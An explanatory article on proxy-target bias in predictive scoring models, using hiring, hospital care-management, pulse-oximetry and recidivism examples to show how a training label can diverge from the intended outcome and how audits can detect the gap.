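# Proxy-target bias in predictive scoring models and how to detect it from model documentation

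## What is a scoring model supposed to predict, and what does it predict instead?

A predictive scoring model uses statistics to turn what an organisation knows about a person into a number, which the organisation uses to help decide what happens to that person. Banks use such scores to choose whom to lend to, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, insurers to set premiums, and online platforms to find comments they may want to remove. The score always predicts a variable in a database, which may not be what the decision should depend on.

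Developers start from past cases whose outcome they know. For each case they take the inputs, which are the facts available at the time of the decision, and a label, which is the variable they want to predict. A learning procedure searches for the formula that best reproduces the labels from the inputs, and the developers test it on cases they held back. The formula gives each new person a score, somebody picks a cut-off, and people above it get a different decision from people below it. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), a research agenda on fairness in machine learning, names three choices that shape this process: what to predict, which inputs to use, and which population to make predictions for. In its example, a bank measures "creditworthiness" by the probability of missing a loan payment.

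### Four things that can come apart

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives a simpler example from hiring, in which an employer wants personable sales staff. Personability is hard to define and harder to measure, so the employer settles for sales figures, which it can monitor easily. Suppose this employer is a chain of electronics shops. It trains a model with the application forms of a few thousand past hires as inputs and their first-year sales as the label. The model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the chain interviews everyone who scores above 60.

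The *intended outcome* is what the hiring decision should depend on, here how well an applicant would serve customers. Researchers also call it the ideal target or the construct, and write it $Y^*$. Nobody has recorded it, and perhaps nobody could. The *stated target* is what the documentation gives as the meaning of the score, which is "predicted job performance" in the chain's brochure. The *recorded label*, written $Y$, is the column in the data that the developers trained the model to predict, here sales in the first twelve months. The *operating objective* is the benefit the chain gets from the score and tunes the cut-off for, such as a lower wage bill per sale.

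A model's stated target, its training label, the outcome its users care about and the way they use its scores can all differ. A hiring model can be advertised as predicting job performance when its label is sales. Even if it is accurately advertised as predicting first-year sales, sales can be a poor guide to good service. And a chain with a perfect measure of service might still set its cut-off to reject excellent applicants whom it expects to ask for more pay. An outsider may see only the stated target, perhaps in a model card (a short structured document on a model's purpose, data, performance and limits). Finding the other three can take an audit, an examination of the deployed model by people other than its developers.

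Passi and Barocas documented this drift at a real company. One of them spent six months in 2017 with the data science team of a large US firm, and their paper follows a project for a subsidiary, "CarCorp", that sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. CarCorp wanted to stop dealers from taking their business elsewhere, and the project manager wanted better "leads". The team first defined a good lead as one that a given dealer could finance, and planned to learn this from dealers' past approvals, but few dealers shared them. The team then turned to credit scores, which CarCorp had, as rough ranges, for about a tenth of its leads, and redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. The resulting model did slightly better than a coin flip at best, and the company halted the project. Each step in what Passi and Barocas call a "chain of proxies" made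 sense to the people who took it. They conclude that teams rarely make such choices with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

CarCorp seems to have been fairly ordinary. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they built targets out of whatever data they had. The data scientists cared about validity, but also about simplicity, predictability, portability to other settings, and the resources a target would require. If their first candidate proved hard to predict, they might swap it for another. Such a swap can raise reported accuracy while moving the label away from the intended outcome. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how often this happens, and none of the interviewees worked in lending or insurance.

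Management researchers had the basic idea decades earlier. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), which updates a 1975 article, collects examples of organisations that reward one behaviour while hoping for another. One insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but not when they were overpaid, so new staff soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Kerr also separates official goals, which are vague enough that nobody objects to them, from operative goals, which specify where the money comes from and what must be given up. A model's stated target and its operating objective often differ in the same way.

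*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) applies Kerr's phrase to algorithms that reproduce racial bias from mismeasured labels. The analogy is good but limited, because Kerr's clerks could know what the company wanted and follow the rewards anyway, while a trained model contains no information about the intended outcome except what the label and inputs carry.

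### When the gap differs between groups

Some gap between intended outcome and recorded label is nearly universal. It becomes *proxy-target bias* when it differs systematically between groups. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for healthcare organisations, call this "label choice bias" and report that it is by far the more common kind in their experience. If both quantities are on the same scale, a simple way to write the label of a person in group $g$ is

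$$Y = Y^* + b_g + \varepsilon$$

where $b_g$ is the average gap in that group and $\varepsilon$ is an error that averages out to zero. Proxy-target bias means that $b_g$ is not the same for every group. Say that shop managers tend to give older staff the quiet weekday shifts. An older and a younger seller who serve customers equally well might then differ by £15,000 in recorded sales, and a model trained on those sales will score older applicants lower wherever the inputs carry information about age.

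Random label noise, such as a mistyped figure or a lucky week, is the $\varepsilon$ on its own. It makes predictions less precise, but it averages out over enough cases. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, use people's height to show how systematic error differs. Repeated measurements with an accurate ruler scatter around the true value, but self-reported heights on dating sites are skewed because men exaggerate more often than women and by more. Collecting more profiles would not reduce that error.

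A *feature proxy* is a different problem. It is a model input, such as a postcode, that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. Even if the chain deleted postcodes from its application forms, its sales figures would understate older sellers' service just as much.

Unrepresentative training data is a separate problem. The label may be fine, but the developers have too few cases from some group, so the formula fits everyone else better. Obermeyer and colleagues give the example of the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a fingertip and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through. Blood oxygen is what the doctor wants to know, so the target is right, but the readings are less reliable for Black patients. The *Playbook* gives training on mostly White patients as a likely cause. However, experiments on live pigs in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on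 pulse oximetry* found that skin pigment itself weakens the signal from which the device calculates oxygen. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, tie the error to melanin combined with the mixed-wavelength light sources in commercial devices. A broader sample of patients may therefore fix only part of the problem.

*The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five pulse oximeters, which England's health service had supplied for home use, with arterial blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients. The devices read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on average for patients with darker skin than for patients with lighter skin. This small difference mattered a great deal at the home scheme's cut-off, which told people to seek help at a reading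 of 94% or below. When the blood sample showed 92% or less, 7.6% to 62.2% of readings for patients with darker skin were still above 94%, depending on the device, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin.

This error could be measured because the oximeter readings could be compared with blood samples. Obermeyer and colleagues argue that basic checks, such as comparing accuracy by group, can expose bias when the target is right but offer no reassurance when it is wrong, because they compare the score with the label. The oximeter study supports the claim that these checks can expose bias when the target is right, but the result depended on the measure used. The overall accuracy measure in the international standard for these devices showed no clear pattern by skin tone, and the problem appeared only when Martin and colleagues counted missed cases. The electronics chain is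 in a worse position because good service has no equivalent of the blood sample to check scores against.

### Calibration, construct validity and disparate impact

A statistician, a social scientist and a lawyer would each ask something different about the chain's score. The statistician would probably begin with *calibration*. A score is calibrated across groups when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. For a score $S$ and groups $a$ and $b$,

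$$E[Y \mid S=s, G=a] = E[Y \mid S=s, G=b] \quad \text{for every } s.$$

If older and younger hires with a score of 70 both go on to sell £200,000 a year, the score is calibrated at that point for sales, $Y$. But the two groups may still differ in $Y^*$, how well they serve customers. If the older hires reached £200,000 while working the quiet shifts, they serve customers better on average than younger hires with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues define bias in terms of $Y^*$, so two people with the same score should have the same underlying need, whatever their race.

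*Construct validity*, a term from the social sciences, is the degree to which a score measures what it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach brought it into the fairness literature because, they argue, computer scientists tend to treat a construct and its stand-in as the same thing and then test only how well a model predicts the stand-in. One of their examples is COMPAS, a US tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and omits crimes that never led to an arrest. Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is always a matter of degree. Establishing validity requires an argument about what the label leaves out, so it can't be computed from scores, labels and group memberships the way calibration for the recorded label can.

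In law, a neutral practice has a *disparate impact* if it burdens a protected group more than others, and no proof of intent is needed. Passi and Barocas give three ways the choice of target can produce disparate impact: the quality the employer selects for may be less common in one group, the label may be less accurate for that group, or the outcome may be harder to predict for that group. Only the inaccurate label is proxy-target bias. The legal concept suits such cases well because a team that picked the most convenient column in its data usually didn't intend to disadvantage anyone.

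US credit rules long contained an "effects test", which barred neutral lending practices that fell disproportionately on protected groups, an effect known as disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has now removed the test, whose wording dates to 1977 according to NCLC, a consumer law centre that opposes the removal. The new rule, in force from 21 July 2026, expressly states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act provides for no disparate-impact liability, according to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). Berry (2026) reported in August that the Federal Trade Commission has also ended its disparate-impact enforcement (*FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two civil rights and community development groups sued over the credit rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback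 of Fair Lending Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has sued to block a new disparate-impact rule in New Jersey (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

### Where the gap comes from

A poorly chosen column is only one reason a label can differ from the intended outcome. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) use "target variable bias" as the umbrella term for these differences and trace it to five sources.

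1. Outcome measurement error: the label differs systematically from the intended outcome, as when a court's tool predicts re-arrest in place of reoffending.
2. Intervention effects: past decisions changed the outcomes now in the records, as when tutoring saved pupils who would otherwise have failed, so that similar pupils look safe without it.
3. Selective labels: outcomes exist only for people who received a certain decision, as with re-arrest on bail, which courts can observe only among defendants they released.
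4. Selection bias: whatever drove past decisions left some groups over- or under-represented in the outcome data, which is why re-arrest models do worse for groups that courts used to refuse bail.
5. Confounding: something missing from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome, such as a remark on the telephone that led a social worker to open an investigation.

Measurement error can occur in any scoring task. The other four arise only when the decision affects the outcome or whether anyone observes it. A loan score can have all five. A comment moderation score can have only measurement error, because an annotator's toxicity rating stays the same whatever the moderator later does with the comment.

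Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, distinguishes *proxy bias* from the wider category of *target specification bias*. In proxy bias, the label and the target are different kinds of thing, such as medical spending and severity of illness, and developers can look for a label of the right kind. Target specification bias can remain even when the label is of the right kind and every entry is correct, because the decision-maker wants to know what would happen under conditions that never held.

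Tal's main case comes from the 1990s, when Rich Caruana worked on models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was death, and there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. Caruana's neural network predicted them well, with an AUC of 0.86 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But a second model, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, produced one saying that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. This was probably because doctors knew asthma was dangerous and often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment kept more of them alive. A hospital that rationed beds by this score would have given asthmatics low priority.

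Cleaner records would not have helped, because the doctors needed the risk of death if all patients received the same care. A hospital could observe that risk directly only by withholding intensive care from asthmatics, so modelers have to infer it from the data plus assumptions about cause and effect. Tal argues that calling the model accurate because it matches the data mistakes the label for the target, since the model matches a variable the doctors did not ask about. The asthma case meets the definition of proxy-target bias because the gap between recorded and intended risk is much wider for asthmatics than for other patients. It also shows that finding such a gap does not always reveal a better column to use as the label.

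The electronics chain has both problems. It could replace sales with customers' ratings of the service, which would at least be the right kind of label. But ratings also depend on the shift, because a customer who has queued on a Saturday is harder to please than one who walks in on a Tuesday morning. The chain wants to know how its applicants would do if managers shared the shifts out evenly, and it has no records of that.

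## Why does the wrong target hurt some groups more, and why do accuracy tests miss it?

Suppose a hospital runs a programme of extra care and wants to give the places to the patients who need them most. It serves two groups, A and B. Each has 100 people at every level of need from 1 to 10, so the groups are equally ill. But people in group B have a harder time getting to a doctor, so each of them costs $750 a year per unit of need, compared with $1,000 in group A. The hospital has records of spending but not of need, so it trains a model to predict next year's spending and offers a place to everyone with a prediction of $6,000 or more.

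Suppose the model predicts everyone's spending to the dollar. In group A, people reach the $6,000 cut-off at need 6, so 500 of them get a place. In group B, a person at need 6 costs $4,500 and a person at need 7 costs $5,250. They reach the cut-off only at need 8, so 300 of them get a place. If the hospital gave out the same 800 places by need, it would take everyone at need 7 or above, 400 from each group. Under the spending cut-off, 100 people in group A get a place at need 6, while 100 sicker people in group B, at need 7, do not.

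Testing this model against the spending records would reveal no problems, because its error is zero in both groups. It is also calibrated, since people with a score of $6,000 go on to cost $6,000 in both groups. A quick check of the label would not reveal a problem either, because the correlation between spending and need across all 2,000 people is 0.96.

### The same result in general

The earlier formula for proxy-target bias gave each group a constant gap, $b_g$. Here the gap grows with need. If a unit of need is worth $1,000, the label is exactly right for group A and too low by $250 per unit of need for group B. To cover cases like this, let $U$ be the whole difference between label and intended outcome, so that $Y = Y^* + U$, and let it depend on anything at all. Among people in group $g$ with score $s$,

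$$E[Y^* \mid S=s, G=g] = E[Y \mid S=s, G=g] - E[U \mid S=s, G=g].$$

If the score is calibrated on the label, the first term on the right is the same for both groups. Subtracting group $b$'s equation from group $a$'s removes it:

$$E[Y^* \mid s, a] - E[Y^* \mid s, b] = E[U \mid s, b] - E[U \mid s, a].$$

Whenever the average error at a given score differs between groups, a score that is calibrated on the label is miscalibrated on the intended outcome by exactly that difference. At a score of $6,000, the average error is zero in group A and −$2,000 in group B, so people in group B are two units sicker than people in group A with the same score. At $3,000, they are only one unit sicker. In this example, the harm is greatest among people with the highest scores, where a programme for the very ill sets its cut-off.

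The equation has no term for accuracy, so a more accurate model would bring the score closer to $Y$ without changing $U$. The usual tests, from AUC to calibration by group, don't detect $U$ because they compare the score only with $Y$. The equation also implies that a score that treats the groups alike on need must be miscalibrated on spending, so a developer who fixes the score can expect worse results on the standard calibration check.

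### The hospital score that predicted spending

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes a very similar case in American hospitals. It examines a commercial score that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The researchers had the inputs, the label, the scores and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get.

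The records came from a large academic hospital and covered 2013 to 2015. The main sample had 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all insured. Each year the hospital scored its patients using the previous year's insurance claims. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. If patients scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked their primary care doctors to consider enrolling them. The stated target was complex health need, and the label was total medical spending in the coming year.

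Obermeyer and colleagues first measured illness by counting active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The researchers also compared laboratory results and vital signs. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol, than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure, for example, was 5.7 mmHg higher.

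The score did predict spending well, however. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, they cost $35,541 and $34,059. Both results can be true because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their surgical and specialist costs were lower, while their costs from emergency visits and dialysis were higher. The researchers suggest several causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, how doctors treat Black patients, and mistrust of the health system.

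Comparing the groups' average scores would not have revealed the bias either, because Black patients' scores were too low only relative to how sick they were. Black patients in the sample were sicker overall (1.90 conditions against 1.20), so they cost more on average and had a slightly higher average score (52nd percentile against 50th).

To show how large the bias was, the researchers simulated a correction. They repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% is not a forecast, because the procedure swaps only White patients for Black ones, leaving sick White patients below the line, and uses the patients' actual illnesses, which no model would know in advance.

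An experiment in the same paper is a better guide to what a different label would achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of the data, changing only the label, and looked at the top 3% of scores in the remaining third.

| Label | Share of all spending in the top 3% | Share of avoidable spending | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
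| Total spending | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but the differences are only a few percentage points. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubles from one model to another. A team choosing between these labels on predictive performance could miss this and conclude that the choice hardly matters.

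Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, choosing at random would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The two teams kept the same inputs and training process but replaced the spending label with an index that combined predictions of health and of spending. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. Some improvement was expected because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses, but the result shows that the inputs already contained much of the necessary information.

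### What later work has confirmed and disputed

Shadmi and Freund (2013) had already warned, in *Targeting patients for multimorbid care management interventions*, that models relying on patients' prior use of care could select patients unfairly. The 2019 study measured the problem. The same month, New York regulators called on UnitedHealth Group, which sells the score, to show there was no problem with it or stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm*. A news report reproduced in the AI Incident Database names Optum as the developer. The company confirmed the numbers but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading".

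Total spending is a poor label even for a buyer who cares only about savings. The programme exists partly to save money, and the score worked as a prediction of spending. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that care management reduces costs mainly by preventing emergencies, and raises some other costs, such as primary care. Avoidable spending would fit the aim of saving money better, and using it as the label in the experiment raised the Black share of the top group from 14.1% to 21.0%.

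Later analyses have mostly supported the finding. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a different method, which compares how learnable the data are for each group. Among high-risk patients, it found a clear difference between Black and White patients when the label was total spending (0.47 on the method's scale) and no significant difference when the label was chronic conditions. Significant differences remained among lower-risk patients. Some commercial scores may not have the problem. The actuarial firm Milliman applied the 2019 study's definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, and found no sign of bias. Milliman was testing its own products, but the result does suggest that the bias depends on how a score is built.

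*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a commentary from September 2026, argues that spending would have passed a conventional test of construct validity as a well-measured quantity. This seems right if spending is meant to measure use of healthcare. If it is meant to measure need, the conventional test compares spending with other signs of illness in each group, which is how the 2019 study found the bias.

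### Should the score predict need or benefit?

Need may also be the wrong target. A place in the programme does the most good when it goes to a patient who would benefit most from it, and the sickest patients may not be the ones who would. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge this. Identifying the patients who would benefit most requires estimating how each patient would fare with and without the programme. Health systems avoid that problem by assuming that the neediest benefit most.

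Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, give the example of a comatose patient on a ventilator, who will be very expensive but has little use for a care manager yet. A patient who has just started insulin may cost less and benefit more. Their study followed 9,266 high-risk adults in Washington State on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One set of clinics kept ranking patients by their predicted risk of emergency visits and hospital stays, while another switched to ranking them by how much the care-management programme would lower that risk. The switch was associated with 92.4 fewer emergency visits and hospital stays per 1,000 member-months (95% interval 72 to 113), and the effect was similar across racial groups. The study did not randomise the clinics, and some of the researchers work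 for Waymark, the company that ran the care-management programme.

Evidence from randomised trials is more mixed on whether organisations can rank people by expected benefit in practice. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, reanalysed five trials, which covered cash grants to very poor families in India, job training, school class sizes, acupuncture for headaches and a liquorice remedy for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, the people at highest risk gained more on average, but risk explained little of the variation in benefit. Ranking by benefit clearly did better than ranking by risk when the researchers let the model see part of the outcomes in advance, even if they gave extra weight to the worst-off. In most of the trials, the information that would really have been available was not enough to estimate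 accurately who would benefit.

The assumption that people with greater need benefit more can also fail completely. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses a model for unemployment insurance whose predicted durations were generally unrelated to how much people gained from the service. The same paper acknowledges that there can be strong moral reasons to put the worst-off first anyway. Data cannot settle whether a program should prioritize the worst-off or the people who would gain most. The choice also matters for disparities. *The High-benefit Approach* warns that some disadvantaged groups are at high risk but gain little from the standard treatment, so they may need a different one.

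Switching the target to benefit does not remove proxy-target bias, because benefit needs a recorded label too. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) accept the finding about spending and argue for judging algorithms by their consequences. But they also describe a lung cancer model that predicts life-years gained from screening. Black Americans have a shorter average life expectancy, partly because of income and where they live, so such a model may predict social disadvantage instead of the benefit of a scan. The Washington study has a similar weakness. Its label for benefit was emergency and hospital visits avoided, and savings on those visits fund Waymark's programme. That label cannot show a benefit for a sick person who never goes to hospital.

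### Why leaving race out does not help

The hospital score's developer excluded race from the inputs, but this gave no protection, as the two-group example shows. Suppose the hospital hides group membership from the model and supplies only last year's spending. If people's spending is stable, the model still predicts it to the dollar, and the same 500 and 300 people get places. The shortfall is in the label, and the model reproduces it from past spending.

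Now suppose the model's only inputs are diagnoses, which reveal a person's need exactly and nothing else. At each level of need, half the people cost $1,000 per unit of need and half cost $750, so the best prediction is $875 per unit. The $6,000 cut-off then falls between need 6 ($5,250) and need 7 ($6,125). The hospital admits 400 people from each group, just as it would if it could rank them by need.

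Yet this score fails a calibration check. People with a score of $6,125 later cost $7,000 if they are in group A and $5,250 if they are in group B. A developer who treats spending as the correct target will conclude that the model overestimates group B, and can "correct" this by adding group membership as an input. The model then predicts spending perfectly, and the split goes back to 500 and 300.

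Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, made this correction on the synthetic version of the hospital data that the 2019 team released. Their first model predicted spending without using race. At the same score, White patients cost more and Black patients had more chronic conditions. When race was added, spending at the 55th percentile became equal for the two groups, but the gap in chronic conditions widened. Leaving race out of a model can therefore limit the harm from a biased label, but fully protecting a group also requires removing every other input that carries the label's error, and insurance claims contain many such inputs.

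### When an extra input makes the score worse

Developers usually assume that extra information can't hurt, since a model can ignore whatever turns out to be useless. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved that this reasoning can fail when the label is biased. Let $X$ be the inputs a model already has and $Z$ an input that the developers might add. Both versions of the model predict the label as well as possible from what they have:

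$$\hat Y_X = E[Y \mid X], \qquad \hat Y_{X,Z} = E[Y \mid X, Z].$$

The theorem compares their average squared errors on the intended outcome:

$$E[(\hat Y_{X,Z} - Y^*)^2] - E[(\hat Y_X - Y^*)^2] = \underbrace{E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X)] - E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X,Z)]}_{\text{improvement on the label}} - 2\,E[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z}, Y^* \mid X)].$$

A positive total means that adding $Z$ made the model worse at predicting $Y^*$, the outcome that matters. The improvement in predicting the label $Y$ adds to this total because the model changes its predictions to follow $Y$, which adds error unless the changes also follow $Y^*$. The covariance term measures how closely the changes follow $Y^*$.

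If the larger model is linear in $Z$, the condition is simpler. Adding $Z$ improves prediction of the label and worsens prediction of the intended outcome if, among people who are alike on $X$, $Z$ rises with one and falls with the other, or is related to the label but not to the intended outcome. The second case applies to group membership in the hospital example, because the model already includes each person's need, so the group adds information only about spending. Adding it cuts the squared error on spending to zero and doubles the squared error on need (at $1,000 a unit).

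This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the linear case, the equation implies that adding $Z$ makes the score worse whenever, given $X$, its covariance with the intended outcome is less than half its covariance with the label (taking the covariance with the label as positive). An input can therefore be slightly informative about the intended outcome and still make the score worse. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that if the label and the intended outcome differ only by independent noise, the usual advice to include every input holds.

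The main example is a court tool that predicts rearrest as a stand-in for reoffending. A simplified model includes each person's criminal behaviour and arrests in each of two periods, and the level of policing in their neighbourhood. Every variable has mean 0 and variance 1. Behaviour and policing each have a positive effect of 0.4 on arrests. If the neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, the correlation between behaviour in the two periods is 0.4. One version of the tool predicts future arrests from past arrests alone, and the other also uses the neighbourhood.

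If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour, formulas in the 2023 preprint by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a covariance, among people with the same number of past arrests, of about +0.31 between policing and future arrests and −0.064 between policing and future behaviour. The second covariance is negative because it takes fewer offences to build up a given arrest record where there are more police. Of two people with the same record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably offended less, and so will probably offend less in future, but is more likely to be arrested again.

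With these values, adding neighbourhood lowers the mean squared error on arrests from 0.95 to 0.84 but raises the error on behaviour from 0.98 to 1.14. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.00, so the tool that better predicts arrests is worse at predicting behaviour than simply using the average. Adding neighbourhood makes predictions of behaviour worse unless its effect on behaviour is at least about 0.38, nearly as strong as its effect on arrests.

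The researchers repeated the exercise with 25,918 real felony arrests from a large US county, using age, past arrests and whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The rearrests were real, but the researchers simulated the offending because nobody records it. Leaving out the district gave better predictions of offending when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts reoffend less than others of the same age and record. Including it gave better predictions when they assumed a strong enough relationship in the other direction. Anyone can calculate an input's covariance with the label from the data, but usually not its covariance with the intended outcome. The decision to include the district therefore depends on an assumption about crime that nobody can check using the arrest records.

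In healthcare, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues could check their models against a measure closer to the intended outcome, which was whether a patient was high-need, with at least three chronic diseases in the following year. They trained two models on the synthetic hospital data to predict spending. One used all 150 inputs, and the other used the 128 left after dropping past spending and demographics. Although both models predicted the same label, the smaller one found more high-need patients and enrolled more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

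### When can anyone tell that a label is biased?

Those comparisons used a second measure, chronic conditions, to stand in for need. Mhasawade and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, to examine when such a measure can be trusted. In the main case, the intended outcome is a cause of the recorded measure, as illness is a cause of spending. The measure is unbiased if it is unrelated to group among people with the same intended outcome. A blood test that depended only on need would meet this requirement, but spending in the hospital example does not, because at a need level of 6 it is $6,000 in one group and $4,500 in the other.

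The check itself is whether people with the same score have the same average on the chosen measure in every group. What anyone can conclude depends on the measure:

| Measure used in the check | Groups match at every score | Groups differ at some score |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | The score treats the groups alike on the intended outcome, but only under further assumptions | The score treats the groups differently on the intended outcome |
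| Biased | The score treats the groups differently on the intended outcome, under further assumptions | No conclusion |

The conclusion at the top right is the firmest. A difference on an unbiased measure proves a difference on the intended outcome, provided the score's other inputs affect the measure only through that outcome, as drawn in the graph. A match proves less, because a noisy measure can hide a real difference. In simulations with 10,000 cases, Mhasawade and colleagues found that the same violation appeared smaller on a noisy unbiased measure than on a precise one. If the measure is a cause of the intended outcome rather than an effect, a match on an unbiased measure is conclusive, while a difference needs the extra assumptions.

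All of this requires at least one measure known to be unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased label without one. They treat chronic conditions as unbiased in the hospital data, but that is open to question because a condition gets into the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. Coots and colleagues likewise point out that a model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed diabetes could underestimate the risk in groups with less access to care.

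The flaw probably strengthens the result here. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness than White patients with the same score, the real difference is larger than the measured one of 4.8 versus 3.8 conditions. A measure biased in a known direction can still show that a score is unfair, though it can't show by how much.

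## How can the gap be tested when the intended outcome is never recorded?

Studying a label on its own will not reveal its error. An organisation with detailed records can compare its score with a better measure of the intended outcome, as the hospital researchers did using chronic conditions. Without such a measure, it can work out how much label error would overturn its conclusions, or check whether the score predicts something it shouldn't.

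### The diagnostic chart

The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* turns the hospital analysis into a chart that other organisations can draw. Obermeyer and colleagues describe roughly these steps:

1. Write down what the decision should depend on and which variable the model predicts. In the *Playbook*'s example, the team using the score knows only that it predicts "risk". The label, a year's spending, turns up in the developer's promotional materials.
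2. Rank people by score and divide them into bins, such as tenths or hundredths. The bins form the horizontal axis.
3. Choose a measure closer to the intended outcome, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Plot its average in each bin, with a separate line for each group and 95% confidence intervals.
4. If the lines are hard to tell apart by eye, run a statistical test on the people above the cut-off.
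5. Repeat with other measures of the intended outcome.

If people with the same score have the same need, the lines coincide. A gap between them means one group has to be sicker to get the same score. The bins should be narrow, because within a wide bin one group may have higher scores than the other, and so be sicker, even if the score is fair.

The chart needs several measures because each has flaws. If measures with different flaws all show the same gap, the finding is much more secure. But comparing them won't reveal a flaw they all share. For example, clinics measure blood pressure much the same way for everyone they see, but blood pressure readings, like diagnoses, miss people who get no care at all.

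The decision also determines what to plot. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with an emergency department that used the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgement of urgency with a prediction of the resources a patient will use. An unnecessary quick assessment does little harm, but a missed critical condition can be fatal, so the team focused on missed cases. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses and test results in the hospital's records. The index caught these conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients.

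### How much label error would overturn a finding?

Courts can't draw this chart for reoffending because nobody has a list of undetected crimes. They can instead use sensitivity analysis, which calculates how large the label error would have to be to change a conclusion. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this method to scores that predict rearrest.

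Their method adds "hidden recidivists" to the data, people who reoffended without being caught. In the simplest version, they assume that there are no false arrests and that police catch every Black defendant who reoffends. They call these assumptions implausible and show how to relax the second. A proportion $\alpha$ of White defendants are hidden recidivists. Even without relaxing the second assumption, $\alpha$ can stand for the extra undetected offending among White defendants.

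Suppose a court scores 1,000 White defendants, and police rearrest 390 of them. The score had rated 180 of the 390 as high risk and 210 as low risk, so its false negative rate, the share of reoffenders it missed, appears to be 210/390, or 54%. Now suppose that another 50 reoffended undetected ($\alpha = 0.05$). If the score rated all 50 as high risk, the true rate is 210/440, or 48%. If it rated all 50 as low risk, the true rate is 260/440, or 59%. In general,

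$$\frac{p_{10}}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha} \;\le\; \text{FNR}^* \;\le\; \frac{p_{10}+\alpha}{p_{10}+p_{11}+\alpha},$$

where $p_{10}$ and $p_{11}$ are the shares of defendants who were rearrested after a low and a high rating. An analyst can raise $\alpha$ from zero until the range includes a value that would reverse the finding.

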